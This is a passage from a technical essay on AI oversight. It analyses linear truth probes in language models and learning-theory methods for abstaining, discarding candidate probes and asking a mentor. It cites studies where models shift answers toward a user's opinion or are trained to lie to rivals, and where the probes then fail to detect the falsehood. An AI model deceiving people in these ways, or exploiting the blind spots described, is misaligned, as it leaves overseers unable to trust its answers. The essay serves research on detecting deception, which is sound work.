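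Layer 12 was a transitional stage in that model, where a direction that ignores negation and one that handles it correctly explained about equal shares of the truth-related variation. Bao and colleagues had used layer 12 or 13 for the 8-billion-parameter models, so the failures on two topics might partly reflect the choice of layer and not only the models' capability.

A probe can also pass a transfer test by relying on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares transfer results that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023 with those of classifiers given only the words. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the probes for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B had accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on negated Spanish translations. The wording classifier scored 0.50, so the probes had found more than wording. But after training on statements that one number is larger than another,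 the probes scored 0.07 and 0.55 on statements that one number is smaller. The wording classifier scored 0.00, presumably because it had learned that statements with the bigger number first are true, and the smaller model's probe did hardly better.

### Different tasks and different situations

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that no shared direction exists. They used seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, and three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, which differs slightly from predicting whether a given statement is true. Probes transferred between similar trivia datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. Probes trained on six datasets also did poorly on the seventh, as did a more complex probe that could route each question to one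 of 16 small networks.

They then tried to make the probes abstain more on an unfamiliar task. With ordinary cut-offs, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers and 52% of right ones. The most cautious method accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of right ones.

Most pairs of Azizian and colleagues' probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they describe as near-orthogonal. That seems too strong, since two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that the plain cosine also counts all dimensions equally, even though activations vary mostly along a few directions. When they weighted each direction by how much the test data vary along it, similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with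 56% for the plain cosine.

Ying and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. The same probes were close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to match the stated opinion of a user who claimed expertise. This failure matters for overseers because in such cases the truth differs from what a person believes, as it does when T and H disagree.

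A one-sentence prompt asking the model to play a dishonest person had a similar effect. In that dataset, a true statement counts as a lie because it violates what the user expects. An AUROC of 0.55 for honesty in this sense is therefore 0.45 for literal truth, so the probes no longer tracked honesty or literal truth.

Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues then found five directions, at right angles to one another, that each work across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a test about insider trading. They also found directions that work in only one domain. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing activations along the shared direction made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while pushing them along most of the narrower directions made it slightly better. The model may therefore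 make little use of the shared direction.

The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. When Azizian and colleagues included all seven tasks in the training data, one probe performed nearly as well as the specialized ones. In both studies, a probe that worked broadly had been trained on labels from the kinds of question it was tested on. Overseers don't have those labels for questions that nobody can check.

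Even with labels, some kinds of questions may have no accurate linear probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* includes statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on such statements reached an AUROC of only 0.82, and one trained on the same task with two cities reached 0.57. The researchers note that the model might encode the answer nonlinearly or at another position in the text.

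A candidate could still be right nearly always on simple facts, but one with an accuracy of 0.85 on logical claims has only a 4% chance of getting 20 labelled ones all right. Overseers could instead let a candidate use a different direction for each type of question. Eight directions and five types give 8^5 = 32,768 combinations. It is simpler to run a separate learner for each type, with at most seven abstentions each, or 35 in total. Sorting the questions by type should be feasible, since Azizian and colleagues found that activations for different tasks form clearly separated clusters. But each learner would need trusted labels for its own type of question.

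### Keeping candidates that make a few errors

The simplest fix is to allow each candidate a fixed number of contradictions, l, and discard it only when it exceeds that number. Zhang and Chaudhuri analyse this case under an assumption they call *l-bias*, that some hypothesis in the set disagrees with at most l of the labels. A disagreement counts whether the hypothesis or the label is wrong.

In the running example, forgiving one contradiction protects T when the expert mislabels the program. But each of the six original labels contradicts a different candidate, so all eight probes survive and the learner still abstains on every kind of statement it abstained on at the start. To narrow the candidates to T and H again, it would need a second label against each quirk, or 12 labels in total. A second wrong label about a program would still eliminate T.

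The cost in abstentions is easy to bound if the learner answers only when all remaining candidates agree and sees a label after every question. Each abstention adds a contradiction to at least one remaining candidate, and so does each answer that the label contradicts. T can collect at most l contradictions and every other candidate l + 1 before it leaves. The abstentions and contradicted answers therefore number at most

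(K − 1)(l + 1) + l.

For eight candidates, this is 7 if l is 0, 15 if l is 1 and 47 if l is 5.

If 1% of 200 labels are wrong, forgiving up to five contradictions keeps a perfect T 98% of the time. However, a probe with a quirk that affects 2% of statements contradicts only about six labels on average, so it is also kept nearly half the time. For a probe that is right 95% of the time, the number of forgiven contradictions, l, has to keep growing with the number of questions. Over 1,000 questions, such a probe makes about 50 errors, which raises the bound to 407.

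Forgiveness also removes the guarantee of zero errors. Suppose T is the only candidate, and the overseers know that it disagrees with at most one label. Any new question could be the exception, so a learner that must never contradict a label has to abstain. As long as the labels agree with T, the exception could still come, and the learner has to abstain on every new question. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that a learner can be forced to abstain forever whenever fewer than l errors are permitted, even if it may randomize. For some infinite sets of hypotheses, the learner needs at least l + d permitted errors to avoid this, where d is the ordinary Littlestone dimension.

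Once the learner may make at least l errors, allowing more errors reduces the total number of errors and abstentions. An inequality in Zhang and Chaudhuri's proof gives these limits on that total for eight candidates.

| Permitted errors | T fits every label | T may contradict one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | no limit |
| 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |

An "error" here is an answer that contradicts the label, even if the label is wrong. If the expert mislabels a program, a correct answer from the learner counts as an error, and repeating the expert's wrong answer does not. The limits in the table therefore apply to disagreements with the labels, not to false answers.

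### Agnostic KWIK learning

*Agnostic* learning theory drops the assumption that one of the hypotheses is exactly right. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, extend knows-what-it-knows learning to this setting by allowing a nonzero approximation error. They show that an efficient learner of this kind still gives an efficient reinforcement learning program, but that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even on simple problems.

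Suppose the probes output probabilities, and T's output is always within 0.1 of the right probability. When T's and H's outputs are within 0.1 of each other, the learner answers with their midpoint. That midpoint is within 0.05 of T's output, so it is within 0.15 of the right probability. If the learner answers 0.6, the right probability could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75, so the overseers couldn't tell whether the statement is more likely true than false.

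The noisy union algorithm may also discard T in favor of H. If the right probability is 0.9, T outputs 0.8 and H outputs 0.99, then H has the smaller squared error on average, and enough questions like this would eliminate T. The learner can prevent this by requesting a label only when the outputs differ by more than 0.2, because H is then always further than T from the right probability on the questions where it requests a label. But its answers may now be off by 0.2 instead of 0.15.

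These calculations hold only if T is nearly right on every question. A probe that confidently gives the wrong answer to 5% of questions is off by almost 1 on those, and a learner that allowed for an error of 1 on every question would have no meaningful accuracy guarantee.

### Matching the best candidate

For questions drawn at random, El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, aim to do as well as the best hypothesis in the set rather than to always be right. Their learner answers only when all the hypotheses with observed error rates within a certain margin of the lowest agree, as does the learner that Gelbhart and El-Yaniv studied later. With high probability, the best hypothesis is among these, so any answer the learner gives matches that hypothesis's answer.

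The margin has to allow for chance in the sample of labelled questions. El-Yaniv and Wiener's formula gives a margin above 1 for eight candidates, 200 labels and δ = 0.05. No error rate exceeds 1, so the learner keeps every candidate whatever the labels are. Their formula also covers infinite sets, and a short list allows a tighter calculation. Hoeffding's inequality puts the observed error rates of all eight candidates within 0.12 of the true ones with 95% probability, so a margin of 0.24 is enough. That still keeps all six flawed probes whose quirks affect 2% of statements. Eliminating them reliably would take about 115,000 labels by this method. Under realizability, 200 labels eliminate each of them with 98% probability.

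Extra labels also help more slowly when no candidate is exactly right. El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound on abstention shrinks at best like θ/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors, where θ is the disagreement coefficient and m is the number of labels. Reducing the bound to a tenth takes roughly 100 times as many labels, compared with about ten times under realizability.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also suggest a practical version that ranks questions instead of using the margin. For each question, the learner finds the best hypothesis that gives the opposite answer and measures how much higher that hypothesis's error rate is on the labelled questions. They call this difference the *disbelief index*, and the learner abstains first where it is lowest.

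After six labels in the running example, T and H have made no errors and the other six candidates have made one each. The index is 0 for the program and the alloy, because T and H are equally good and give opposite answers. For a new statement that only N gets wrong, such as one about gold, the index is 1/6. All eight candidates agree about the proof. The overseers can therefore have the learner answer about gold and the proof and abstain on the program and the alloy, without permanently discarding N.

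In experiments with linear classifiers on six medical datasets, this ranking worked better than abstaining near the boundary on five and about equally well on the sixth. On a diabetes dataset, abstaining near the boundary never brought the error rate below 8%, however often the classifier abstained, while this ranking brought it down to zero.

In the theorem, the best candidate is the one that agrees most often with the labels, so if experts labelled a random sample of programs and missed the hidden flaws, the learner would satisfy the theorem by giving H's answers. Even with correct labels, the best candidate's error rate can be higher on the answered questions than overall. If that candidate is wrong on 5% of all questions, and the learner gives its answers to half of them, including all the ones the candidate gets wrong, 10% of the learner's answers are wrong.

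### A grain of truth

In the talk that MIRI published, Taylor described a different way to weaken realizability. The learner starts with a *prior* Q, which gives a probability to every possible answer sheet, meaning a complete list of answers to all the questions. The right answer sheet comes from an unknown distribution P. Taylor's *grain of truth* condition is

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/c for every answer sheet f,

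where c is a constant. Q may be badly wrong, but it can't be more than c times too low about anything.

Any event is therefore at most c times as probable under P as under Q. So if the learner's total chance of error is at most δ/c under its own prior, the real chance is at most δ.

Suppose Q gives each of the eight probes a probability of 1/8, and T is certain to be right. Then c is 8, so to keep the real chance of error below 5%, the learner has to keep its own estimate of that chance below 0.6%. Every survivor started with a probability of 12.5%, so the learner can't contradict any of them, which is the unanimity rule again. If the right answer sheet matches none of the eight probes, Q gives it a probability of zero, and no value of c satisfies the condition. For a short list of probes, the grain of truth condition still requires the right one to be on the list.

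The condition becomes more useful if Q also covers imperfect probes. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and Q gives half its probability to the eight probes and half to the 8,000 answer sheets that differ from one of them on exactly one question, so that each of these sheets gets 1/16,000. If the right answer sheet matches T's except on one question that an adversary has chosen, c is 16,000, and the learner has to keep its own estimate of error below about 3 in a million, which is less than the probability of a single answer sheet. For any unlabelled question, some remaining answer sheet differs from its probe on that question, so the learner always abstains, just as in Zhang and Chaudhuri's result for a single candidate.

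If the exception is instead equally likely to fall on any of the 1,000 questions, c is only 16. The learner's estimate may then be as high as 0.3%, which allows it to answer a limited number of questions on which T and H agree. So the same probe with a single error can be usable or useless, depending on whether the error falls at random or an adversary places it.

Taylor described this research as unfinished. Initial results suggested that a learner could do well under the condition and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some cases, such as when it sees labelled questions one at a time.

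## The assumption that an abstention is followed by a true label

With eight probes, a KWIK learner abstains at most seven times, because every abstention is followed by a correct label and every such label eliminates at least one probe. Without the label, no probe is eliminated, so when someone asks about the same program the next day, T and H still disagree and the learner abstains again. The proof therefore limits the number of labels, and it limits the number of abstentions only because a KWIK learner, by definition, receives a label after each one.

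### Candidates that no available label can separate

Let C be the set of questions the overseers can get a correct label for. Two candidates are *twins* if they give the same answer to every question in C. In the running example, C contains the statements people can check, and T and H are twins.

1. A label for a question in C contradicts both twins or neither, so the learner discards them together or keeps them together.
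2. The right hypothesis never contradicts a correct label, so it survives, and all its twins survive with it.
3. Wherever the right hypothesis and a twin differ, two survivors disagree. The learner abstains there every time, however many labels it has seen.

The number of abstentions on questions in C is still limited. Each one eliminates at least one candidate and all its twins, so if the candidates form J groups of twins, the learner abstains at most J − 1 times. The eight probes form seven groups, since T and H share one, so the limit is six. Abstentions on questions outside C have no limit, and if people ask about a million programs with well-hidden flaws, the learner abstains a million times.

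Unanimous answers are still correct when some labels are missing. The two-line proof requires the labels to be right, but not any particular number of them. A missing label can only leave extra hypotheses in the version space, which may turn an answer into an abstention.

A better learner can't avoid this, because the labels fit T and H equally well and any answer about a disputed program is wrong under one of them. If the learner answers 1,000 such questions, its expected errors if T is right and its expected errors if H is right add up to 1,000, so at least one of the two numbers is 500 or more. This holds even if the learner uses randomness.

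Rare labels would be far better than none. If every abstention had an independent 1% chance of being followed by a correct label, eight probes would cause at most 700 abstentions on average. But the chance probably depends on the question. Overseers get a label for a program when they find its flaw, and most of the flaws they find are ones a typical evaluator would find too. H is right about those programs, so their labels don't eliminate it.

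### A laboratory pair

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced something very close to twins in real models. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The prescribed answer is the true bit for an ally and the opposite bit for a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore the same label on ally trials, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*, so training a truth probe on those trials is the same calculation as training a probe for the prescribed answer. Because the two labels are opposites on rival trials, the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1 there.

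Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it gave rivals the false answer in every test. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, though it had about twice as many examples, and both probes may have been detecting a copy of the bit in the prompt. In two other models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969. The ally labels alone don't determine whether such a probe will rank rival trials correctly or backwards.

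The pair of probes most like T and H comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials for the same prompt. On the rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. Overseers with labels only for ally trials would have had no reason to discard either.

### Teachers with gaps in their knowledge

Learning theorists have long studied teachers who can't answer everything. In *Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (Frazier, Goldman and colleagues, 1994), the learner has to acquire what the teacher knows and also identify where the teacher's knowledge stops. The paper shows that this is possible for some sets of rules, such as boxes in d dimensions. Such a learner could spare the overseers programs they can't judge. It would still have no basis for choosing between T and H, because the teacher can't answer any question on which the two differ.

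*Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, 2016) studies a labeller that may decline to answer or answer wrongly. Its algorithm automatically makes fewer requests when the labeller is better informed. The paper builds on earlier research in which the labeller declines more often close to the boundary between true and false. When the boundary is a cut-off on a line, these abstentions slow the learner down, but an occasional answer near the cut-off still narrows the range where it could lie. T and H, however, differ across a whole region in which the labeller always declines.

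### Who sees which label

| Setting | When the learner gets feedback | What it gets | What a theorem limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK (Li and colleagues) | after every abstention | the correct label | abstentions, with no errors |
| Selective classification (Gangrade and colleagues) | after every abstention | the correct label | errors, and abstentions beyond those of the best error-free candidate |
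| Asking a mentor (Plaut and colleagues) | after every request for help | the mentor's action | requests, and how much less safe the learner is than the mentor |
| The overseers' position | after an abstention on a checkable statement | the correct label | abstentions on checkable statements only |

Gangrade and colleagues had in mind a device such as a smart speaker, which handles easy requests and sends hard ones to a large model on a server. Sending a request counts as an abstention, and the server's answer is the label. The speaker's own classifiers may never be good enough for some requests, so it may have to abstain on them forever. The theorem therefore counts only abstentions beyond those of the best error-free candidate, which may itself abstain. If the overseers' list contained T, T would be that candidate, and every abstention on a program would count because T never abstains.

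The method's random checks depend on the server being able to label anything, at a price. If the learner had eight probes and a million programs that nobody could label, none of its roughly 2,800 checks would return a label, and it could give H's wrong answer to the other 997,000 programs. The unanimity rule is much safer when labels are unavailable.

### Asking a mentor what to do

A mentor can sometimes help without knowing the true label. Even if nobody can tell whether the program has a hidden flaw, a careful engineer can still advise against running it on anything important. Plaut and colleagues study a learner that asks for such actions.

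In each round, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks. If it asks, a mentor with a fixed policy shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities over all rounds is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. *Regret* is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The learner never observes the probabilities, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened. As the number of rounds grows, regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks should both go to zero.

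The model also assumes *local generalization*, the condition mentioned earlier that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as asking again. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) for the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there. Then for some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

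Plaut and colleagues show that, even with this assumption, a learner's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of situations in which it asks for help goes to zero. In their construction, the mentor is perfectly safe, and each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. That interval is divided into equal sections, each with one safe action and one risky one, and the learner can't infer from one section which action is safe in another. The risky action is harmless at the edges of a section and worst in the middle.

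If L = 1 and there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, the risky action never has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. If the learner asks 1,000 times, it finds the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. It takes the risky action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The learner could ask about every section if there were far fewer of them, and it would probably avoid catastrophe if there were a million, because each risk would be so small. For the worst case, the number of sections must grow faster than the number of requests but slower than the number of rounds.

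### When asking for help works

The mentor in that construction could have any of 2^10,000 policies. The positive theorem instead assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set with a finite Littlestone dimension, or with a finite VC dimension if the situations aren't too concentrated in any one region.

1. Give each policy in the set a weight. If the set is infinite, use a finite approximation to it.
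2. In a small random share of rounds, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees.
3. In the other rounds, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Take that action if the mentor chose it in a sufficiently similar earlier situation. Otherwise, ask.

The weights limit how often the learner departs from the mentor's policy, and the similarity test limits the harm of each departure. If n numbers describe a situation, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret over t rounds shrinks like t^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests grows like t^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million rounds, this gives about 100,000 requests with n = 1 and 530,000 with n = 5.

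The theorem fails without local generalization, even for a set as simple as intervals. Suppose that one mistake is fatal and that the mentor takes an unusual action in one section out of 10,000, but the learner doesn't know which. A learner that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds has at least a 90% chance of never asking about that section. About 100 rounds will fall in it, so a learner that never asks about it will almost certainly make a fatal mistake. A short list of policies avoids this problem if one of them is exactly the mentor's. With eight policies on the list, the enumeration algorithm needs at most seven requests to copy the mentor perfectly, without any notion of similarity.

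### Mistakes that change what comes next

In the first model, the learner's actions don't have to earn any reward, and the learner is judged against the mentor in the same situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where an action can permanently change which situations are reachable. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't undo the choice. Some definitions of regret would count a learner in Hell as a success, because every action available there is equally good. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor separately from the same starting point, so ending up in Hell counts toward the learner's regret.

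Their proof has three steps. The first converts a learner that needs feedback in every round into one that requests it at random. The second makes the learner also send requests in unfamiliar situations, which keeps it nearly as safe as the mentor. The third shows that any learner with this safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward per round as the mentor in an irreversible environment. Both the lost reward and the number of requests grow like t^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring logarithms and constants. Over a million rounds, that means about 316,000 requests with n = 5 and about 998,000 with 4,096 activation dimensions, so in the second case the learner would hardly ever act on its own. The method also needs to measure exactly how far a situation is from earlier ones, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

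An earlier approach uses probabilities over world models instead of distances. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) plans for the worst of the world models it still finds plausible. It asks the mentor only when, under a randomly drawn model, the mentor would do better than this pessimistic estimate by a sufficient margin. The probability of asking goes to zero over time.

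### If the mentor is wrong

All of these results compare the learner with the mentor, not with the truth. In the work on irreversible environments, realizability means only that the mentor's policy is in the set, good or bad. If the overseers make a typical evaluator the mentor and ask for verdicts on statements, H counts as the correct hypothesis. As with the expert's wrong label earlier, the learner discards T and never needs to ask again. A falling number of requests is evidence that the learner can predict the mentor, but not that the mentor is right.

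The labels used to train truth probes have the same limitation because, as *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, they come from human knowledge.

Asking a cautious mentor for actions is safer than asking for verdicts. An engineer who refuses to run unverified programs doesn't need to know which ones are flawed, and a learner that copies this policy doesn't need to choose between T and H. But the overseers lose the use of many sound programs. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

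A learner can sometimes do better than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent eventually earns the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The result assumes finitely many situations and hypotheses. To do better than the evaluator, the overseers need evidence on questions that the evaluator gets wrong.

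### Choosing or making questions with known answers

The easiest labels to get are for the checkable statements that CAL would select, on which the survivors differ. These labels can separate T from N, O, A, M, U and D, but not from H. If a long search finds no checkable statement on which two survivors differ, they may be twins, and the overseers should stop using labels of that kind to try to separate them.

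Overseers can also make a question whose answer they know. They could insert a well-hidden security flaw into a program, and they would then know that statement 7 is true of it without having to find anything. A typical evaluator who sees only the finished program would answer "false", so the label eliminates H. Similarly, Jayabahu has labels for the rival trials because the experiment set the secret bit. Planted flaws can't separate T from a candidate that recognizes planted flaws but agrees with the evaluator about natural ones, so they should resemble natural flaws as closely as possible.

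### Waiting for the answer

Some questions that nobody can answer today will have known answers next month. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used such questions to train a language model to forecast. They used news articles to generate 5,620 yes-or-no questions about events days to weeks ahead. A second model with access to later articles determined the answers, and they discarded questions that it couldn't resolve confidently. Training on the outcomes reduced the first model's average squared error on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus from 0.247 to 0.179. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains models on forecasting questions that don't have a fixed list of possible answers.

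Overseers could use such outcomes to choose between probes. They wouldn't always have to wait, because they could use past events that happened after the model's training data ended. If a probe for human opinion reports what people expected beforehand, events that surprised people count against it. No model foresees every event, so the probes would have to output probabilities, and the overseers would have to compare squared errors. If T gives the correct probability of 0.7 each time and H gives 0.5, the earlier calculation for two probes requires about 150 independent outcomes. Mistakes by the model that determines the outcomes would add noise.

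A delay weakens the KWIK bound but doesn't remove it. Suppose the label for each abstention arrives before the D-th question after it. The learner can then abstain at most D times before the list loses at least one candidate, so it abstains at most (K − 1) · D times. With eight probes and 1,000 questions a week, a six-week delay allows up to 42,000 abstentions, and the delay for statement 8, about the alloy, is fifty years.

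### Investigating a few disputed questions

Overseers can also investigate one program far more thoroughly than they could investigate thousands. Once only T and H are left, a single correct label is enough to decide between them.

Two papers from 2025 study when such labels are worth obtaining. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, the learner decides for each case whether to obtain the label or predict it, and tries to obtain as few labels as possible while keeping its error rate below a limit with high probability. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, the agent either asks an expert or guesses, and learns only from the expert's answers. Both approaches need the investigation or the expert to supply a label on request. When the list is short and no errors are permitted, the overseers can follow a simpler rule and investigate the first disputed question that looks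 feasible.

For security flaws, the evidence is often one-sided. A working attack proves that a program has a flaw, which would eliminate H. If H is right and the program is sound, a search for attacks finds nothing, but a search can also miss a real flaw. Eliminating T would take a proof that the program is secure, which may be feasible only for small programs. Overseers who treat a failed search as the label "false" risk discarding T when it is right.

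A ninth candidate, R, tracks what people would conclude after the best investigation they could carry out, with as much time as they needed. R is right wherever any of these methods gives the overseers a correct label, including for planted flaws and past events. R therefore agrees with T even on this larger set of questions, so no correct label can rule it out, and the learner abstains forever wherever the two differ. They differ about flaws that nobody ever discovers, which may do no harm, but also about flaws that an attacker exploits without anyone else ever noticing.
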